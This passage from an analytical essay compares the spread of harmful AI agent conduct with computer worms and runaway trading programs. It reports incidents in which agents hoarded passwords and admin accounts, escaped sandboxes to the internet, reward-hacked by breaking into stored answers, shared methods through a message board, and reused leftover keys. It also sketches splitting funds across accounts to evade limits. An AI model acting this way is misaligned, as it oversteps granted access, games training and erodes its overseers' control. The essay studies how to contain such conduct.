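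The Hugging Face breach led to a much broader stop. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service on which its models run code during training. It restored a restricted version fairly quickly and then decided case by case which work could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the largest planned training runs were still on hold on 18 August. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the largest one on 28 August.

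The September incident led to another pause. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. They succeeded in several ways and reached the live internet, and the company fixed the weaknesses they had used. It said it had found no route that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

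The two-week pause and the 11-day pause total about 25 days in just over ten weeks. A model typically leads Epoch's capability index for about seven weeks, so OpenAI lost roughly half that time to the pauses. This hurt OpenAI competitively, but less than it might appear, because the company could use its computers for other work.

On 7 August, OpenAI further restricted its new Astra model because early evidence suggested that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while other models received 17.2% more. OpenAI said this increase offset about 85% of the decline. The figures imply that Astra-class models' share of this computing power fell from about a quarter to about a tenth.

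In the selection equation, a disadvantage of 15% a day would take a week to produce a change that large. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 1% a day at its fastest. A developer can therefore shift resources away from a model much faster than the market usually shifts money towards one. But OpenAI did this once, in response to Astra's capabilities rather than its actions, and later released the model in September.

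### Did the conduct help the models spread?

The agents in the Hugging Face incident were acquisitive. They collected passwords, gained control of computers and created administrator accounts for later use, and OpenAI's staff had to remove 22 of those accounts on 20 July. But this did not bring the models any customers. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that only a few OpenAI employees used and that OpenAI never intended to release. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale, but the version in the test ran with fewer safeguards than the commercial one. OpenAI also decided how many agents to run, and had started tens of thousands for the test.

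The conduct did spread in other ways, beginning with training. OpenAI's training system had rewarded similar behaviour before the attack. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it, and was rewarded for a correct answer. When OpenAI reviewed the training records after the attack, it found that cheating and unauthorised probing had become more common as training went on. Unauthorised messages between agents had stayed at about the same level overall, but more serious ones, such as those sharing data, had increased sharply.

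This resembles the process Lo and Zhao model, in which more training moves an agent further towards whatever its evaluator rewards. OpenAI says it had corrected the vast majority of the cheating methods it had observed. But methods it had not noticed could still earn rewards, and the habit of cheating became part of the model's weights. In those training runs, cheating therefore spread faster than people corrected it. OpenAI shut down the research model and the versions derived from it only after the attack, which stopped new copies from inheriting the habit through those weights.

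Running agents also picked up the conduct from one another through the message board. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message on the main board, and about 1,200 had joined by 13 July. Some of this growth came from new groups of agents that OpenAI started on 10 and 11 July. Still, an agent could learn a method from the board far faster than a developer can train or release a model.

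Access could also outlast the agents that had gained it. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control. The later agents could benefit from the earlier agents' hoarding without inheriting any of their habits.

It is harder to say how much of the conduct came from training and how much from the unusual test. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks that to find out, outside researchers would have to run the models themselves, search the training data for similar incidents, and ideally train versions without certain parts of the data to see whether the behaviour changed. The answer matters for correction because a bad test is quicker to fix than behaviour learned in training.

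The known commercial effects were negative. OpenAI shut down one model family and paused training on others. It later cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model tended to exceed its authorised task. These decisions suggest that flagrant acquisitive behaviour can count against a model when its developer discovers it.

It is uncertain how far this applies to products in ordinary use. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that its agents were more than a hundred times less likely to compromise outside systems when they ran with the instructions and software of its commercial products. Customers would therefore probably see such conduct less often than the incidents suggest. But the incidents came to light largely because the agents set off security alarms or broke into somebody else's systems. A purchasing agent that kept logins its users had given it would do neither, so its conduct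 might go unnoticed.

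## Computer worms, trading algorithms and automatic safeguards

Computer worms and automated trading systems were acting faster than people could react long before AI agents existed, and researchers measured their speeds closely. A worm copies itself from one computer to another without human help, so past outbreaks show how well correction works against something that spreads quickly. Trading programs do not reproduce, but they can do a lot of damage before anyone stops them.

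### Code Red and Slammer

On 19 July 2001, a worm called Code Red began attacking web servers that ran Microsoft software. Each infected computer tried random internet addresses until it found another computer with the same flaw. Code Red infected almost 360,000 computers in fourteen hours. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) puts its doubling time at about 37 minutes.

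Slammer, which appeared on 25 January 2003, doubled every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes it had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable computers, or at least 75,000 machines. Code Red had to wait for a reply from each address it tried, but Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet and needed no reply, so an infected computer could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. After about three minutes, the copies used so much bandwidth that they slowed each other down.

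If each round of correction removed 90% of the infections, then by the earlier formula people would have needed a round at least every two hours to hold back Code Red, and every 28 seconds for Slammer.

Many network operators began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, but by then the worm had reached almost every computer it could infect. Microsoft had published a patch six months earlier, but many owners had not installed it. Most of Code Red's victims took sixteen days to fix the flaw it exploited, and thousands had still not done so after six weeks.

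Slammer was easy to notice because it clogged networks. Moore and colleagues warn that if it had stopped spreading after ten minutes and lain dormant, investigators would probably have needed hours or days just to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines.

### Reaction time and coverage

In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated how quickly defenders would have to block a worm like Code Red. In their model, 360,000 computers are vulnerable and each infected one tries ten random addresses a second. The infected share, *i*, changes according to

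d*i*/d*t* = β*i*(1 − *i*)

where β is the rate at which one infected computer finds vulnerable ones at the start of the outbreak. The solution is the same S-shaped curve that the selection equation gives, with β in place of *s*. The internet had about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so roughly one attempt in 12,000 succeeds, and an infected computer takes about twenty minutes to find its first victim.

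Moore and colleagues compared address blacklisting, which blocks all traffic from computers known to be infected, with content filtering, which blocks any traffic that contains the worm's code. They counted a defence as successful if, with 95% certainty, it kept infections to 1% of vulnerable computers after 24 hours.

Blacklisting succeeded if it took less than twenty minutes to react, because the average infected computer was then cut off before it could infect another. Filtering could take up to two hours and still succeed, because a single detection was enough to block every later copy. Blacklisting is like switching off purchasing agents one by one, while filtering is like correcting the instruction file they all share. But filtering would be no better than blacklisting against a worm that rewrote itself for each new victim, because its copies would not be recognisably alike.

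Faster worms left much less time to respond. To keep infections to 10% when a worm tried 100 addresses a second, filtering had to begin within 18 minutes and blacklisting within three. At 1,000 addresses a second, even filtering had to begin within two minutes.

These deadlines hold if every network filters. Moore and colleagues then used a map of the real internet to model filtering by only some networks.

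| Networks that filter | Worm's speed | Reaction time | Computers infected after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of customer networks | 10 attempts a second | 2 hours | More than 25% |
| The 20 best-connected internet providers | 10 attempts a second | 2 hours | Less than half |
| The 40 best-connected providers | 10 attempts a second | 2 hours | Less than 5% |
| The 100 best-connected providers | 100 attempts a second | Any, even under a second | At least 18% |

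The hundred providers in the last row could block about 99% of the routes between vulnerable computers. With nothing blocking it, a worm of that speed would double roughly every 83 seconds. Blocking 99% of its attempts would lengthen the doubling time to about 2.3 hours, which still allows ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase, in a day. Past a certain point, reacting faster does not help, so defenders have to close the remaining routes or slow the worm itself. A vendor faces the same problem if it can update its own servers in seconds but cannot reach customers who run its agent on their own servers.

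Moore and colleagues also discuss slowing worms by limiting how often each computer may contact addresses that are new to it. If every computer had such a limit, worms would spread up to ten times more slowly, with little disruption to ordinary use. A comparable rule for AI agents might cap the number of new copies one account could start in an hour.

### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then largely recovered within minutes. A fund manager had been using an automated program to sell about $4 billion of E-Mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. Standing orders to buy a large fund that tracks the same index fell to a quarter of their morning level.

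At 2:45:28, the futures price dropped 12.75 points, a little over 1%, in about half a second. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange's operator, CME Group, said the drop triggered an automatic five-second pause in trading. Drum (2010) quotes the regulators' finding that selling pressure eased during the pause, more buyers came in, and prices stabilised when trading resumed.

Nobody had to notice the fall or decide what to do, and the exchange's software did not need to identify the cause. People took much longer to identify it. CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the joint report of the two US market regulators, came out 147 days after the crash. In 2015, US authorities alleged that a London trader had also contributed to the crash by placing sell orders that he meant to cancel.

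The pause did not correct the selling program, which kept running until 2:51, by which time prices were rising. FIA, a futures industry association, reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal but that there were far fewer orders than before. The pause gave other traders time to return, much as a filter against a worm gives computer owners time to install a patch.

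The pause also covered only one market. CME Group says share prices kept falling after the futures had stopped, because stock exchanges had no equivalent safeguard. CME has an interest in crediting its own system, but slides by the SEC and CFTC (2010) also date the rebound from the pause. A single crash cannot show whether prices would have recovered without the pause.

The New York Stock Exchange had a rule that slowed trading in volatile shares, but other exchanges did not. SEC chairman Mary Schapiro says in Euromoney's *FX comment* that such differences made the disruption worse. According to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*, exchanges cancelled nearly 21,000 trades in the following weeks. They also adopted a common rule that halted trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10% or more within five minutes.

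### Knight Capital's missing stop

On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost control of its software for 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. An obsolete program on that server began to send orders and could not detect when it had bought or sold enough. It made over four million trades while handling 212 customer orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

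Knight's system had sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. Soon after the market opened, senior employees saw unwanted shares building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not automatically stop trading. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, so anyone watching had to know it already.

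By the end, Knight had unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion. If they had built up at a steady rate, the account would have passed its limit in about one second. An automatic stop could have prevented nearly all of the loss. If an employee had taken a minute to react, the unwanted positions would have reached about $148 million at that rate.

Knight's staff also made the problem worse while trying to find the fault. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the obsolete program on those servers too. Any hurried correction carries this risk, which is a good reason to stop a system before diagnosing it. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect from the market.

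### Events faster than human response

Many market disturbances are much shorter than either of these. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) searched price records timed to the thousandth of a second for sudden crashes and spikes. They counted cases where a price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8%. Gizmodo reports that they found 18,520 lasting less than 1.5 seconds between January 2006 and February 2011, or about 14 per trading day.

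Such events became much more common at durations too short for people to respond. An earlier version of the study, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), put the change at about 0.65 seconds for crashes and 0.95 seconds for spikes. Johnson and colleagues interpret the change as a transition to a machine-only phase with its own patterns of behaviour.

The timing of these events does not show why they happen. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, compared several years of US data and found that liquidity played the dominant role. Liquidity is how easily traders can buy or sell without moving the price. If few people are offering to buy, an ordinary sale can instantly push the price down several levels. A safeguard might therefore do more good by keeping enough buyers in the market than by restraining the fastest programs.

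### The costs of limits set in advance

In all of these cases, a safeguard can keep up with fast software if people set a limit beforehand and let a machine apply it. The purchasing agent's vendor could make every supplier login expire a day after its order closes and return unused money automatically. This would stop most hoarding without anyone needing to notice it, and would remove much of the accumulating variant's advantage, since old logins would no longer speed up new orders.

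Blacklisting can cut off a healthy computer because of a false alarm. Slammer was unusually easy to filter because it used a channel that few important services needed. Moore and colleagues, who studied the worm, say that blocking it could have done more harm than the worm did if it had used the same channel as ordinary web traffic.

Automatic checks on fast systems also produce many false alarms, even if the checks are rarely wrong. Suppose a company's 1,000 agents each take 60 actions an hour, and one action in 100,000 is harmful. A monitor that caught every harmful action but wrongly stopped one harmless action in 1,000 would make about 60 stops an hour, and 99% of them would be mistakes. If a person needed ten minutes to review each stop, the company would need ten reviewers on duty at all times and would be tempted to make the monitor less strict.

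Rules also miss problems that nobody anticipated. In October 2011, ten months before its collapse, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because a system traded on leftover test data. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether other systems might send faulty orders. The SEC criticised changes that only stopped "the exact problem at hand from recurring". Likewise, a purchasing agent limited to $5,000 in any one account could hold $98,000 by spreading its reserves across twenty accounts of $4,900. A limit on the total would be harder to get around, and its author would not have to predict how an agent might divide the money.

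### AI Impacts' argument from speed

People can keep some control over events that are too fast for them to follow by setting limits in advance. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* gives reasons to doubt that this will be enough. It argues that AI may change technology and society very rapidly, leaving people less time to notice problems, prepare for them and choose a response. Events could eventually move so fast that human involvement became negligible, and a future that people were not steering would probably be bad for them. The page compares this to driving, where a car travels some distance before the driver touches the brake, so perfect brakes do not help if the driver has no time to react.

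Slammer and the flash crash support the claim that people can be too slow to intervene while an event is happening. But in the flash crash, a rule people had written beforehand stopped the fall in futures prices, so human control did not depend on human reaction time.

This reply works only while the rules remain suitable, and AI Impacts notes that foresight and preparation also take time. A defence that could react to Code Red within two hours would have been useless eighteen months later against Slammer, whose infections doubled about 260 times as fast. The argument is strongest if AI systems change faster than people can revise the limits on them.

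AI Impacts also lists several counterarguments. It is unclear whether AI will speed up change more than other technologies have, or whether deliberate steering has played much part in civilisation's survival. The same argument would justify alarm about many technologies, and a prediction as extreme as human extinction needs strong evidence. Another counterargument is that AI will also speed up risk detection and response, which is the point most relevant to whether correction can keep up with spread. Cybersecurity is a good test of this because both attackers and defenders use AI.

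### Cyber defence in 2026

The US telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly study of security breaches. The latest edition covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon's 2026 DBIR* (2026). Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that attackers got in more often through software flaws than with stolen passwords, for the first time in the study's 19-year history.

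SecurityWeek gives the figures for repair:

| Measure | Previous year | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to patch a flaw fully | 32 days | 43 days |
| Share of flaws on a US government list of known exploited vulnerabilities that organisations fully patched | 38% | 26% |
| Number of listed flaws the median organisation had to patch | – | About 50% higher |

Organisations may have repaired about as many flaws as they did the year before. If the 50% increase applied to all organisations, they had 150 flaws to patch for every 100 the year before. They fully patched 39 of those 150, compared with 38 of the earlier 100. The number not fully patched rose from 62 to 111 because discoveries increased while the capacity for repair stayed roughly constant.

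AI was probably not the main cause. The breaches happened between November 2024 and October 2025, before the 2026 models existed. Verizon's researchers blame the growing backlog more than AI-assisted attacks. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* adds, however, that new models will probably make the problem worse.

AI that finds flaws faster can lengthen the backlog of unrepaired flaws, even when defenders use it. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* argues that the number of reported flaws is growing while the capacity to repair them stagnates. It says the backlog has forced some reporting programmes to close, including the one for cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data.

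Some evidence suggests that AI speeds up the earlier stages of defence. SC Media reports Google's claim that its security agents can cut an investigation from half an hour to a minute. Nobody has independently confirmed this, and Google sells the product. The agents can also write rules that detect attacks on a flaw before it is repaired. But people still make the decisions with serious consequences, and some programs are too fragile or too important to patch immediately. Saving 29 minutes on an investigation would shorten a 43-day repair by less than 0.1%.

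Faster detection can still help if it leads to faster containment. A company that spots an intruder within a minute and isolates the affected computer may avoid most of the damage, even if the flaw remains for weeks. Here, AI Impacts' counterargument holds for containment but not yet for repair. But until the company fixes the flaw, every new attacker can use it, and containment has to work each time.

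Attackers are getting faster too. PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond* summarises reports from Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The reports describe attackers' agents that scan for weaknesses, try passwords and change their approach when they meet resistance, sometimes within minutes. These agents often leave bursts of activity that defenders can recognise. Many of the attacks succeed through basic security gaps that companies could have closed.

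### Where the comparison with AI agents fails

Code Red and Slammer could not change their methods in response to defenders. Once a filter recognised Slammer's code, it could block every copy. AI agents can try another method when one is blocked, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 when they regained internet access within two days of a repair. The simulated deadlines for worms are therefore probably too generous for agents that adapt, because defenders may have to react again to each new method.

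The futures exchange also had an advantage over AI developers, because all trading in E-Mini futures passed through its computers and it could pause the entire market. No single operator can stop all AI agents, since many companies run them, some on models that anyone can download. The stock market was closer to this situation, with trading spread over several exchanges that had different rules. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* describes financial markets as having no real-time controller and concludes that protection depends on choosing the right trading rules.

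Worms and runaway trading programs were also easier to oppose. No computer owner wanted Slammer, and Knight had a strong reason to stop a program that was losing $10 million a minute. But the office manager who gets laptops two days early may want to keep the purchasing agent as it is. An automatic limit on the agent's logins would have to stay in place despite complaints from the people it inconvenienced, and a vendor that imposed one could lose customers to a rival that did not.
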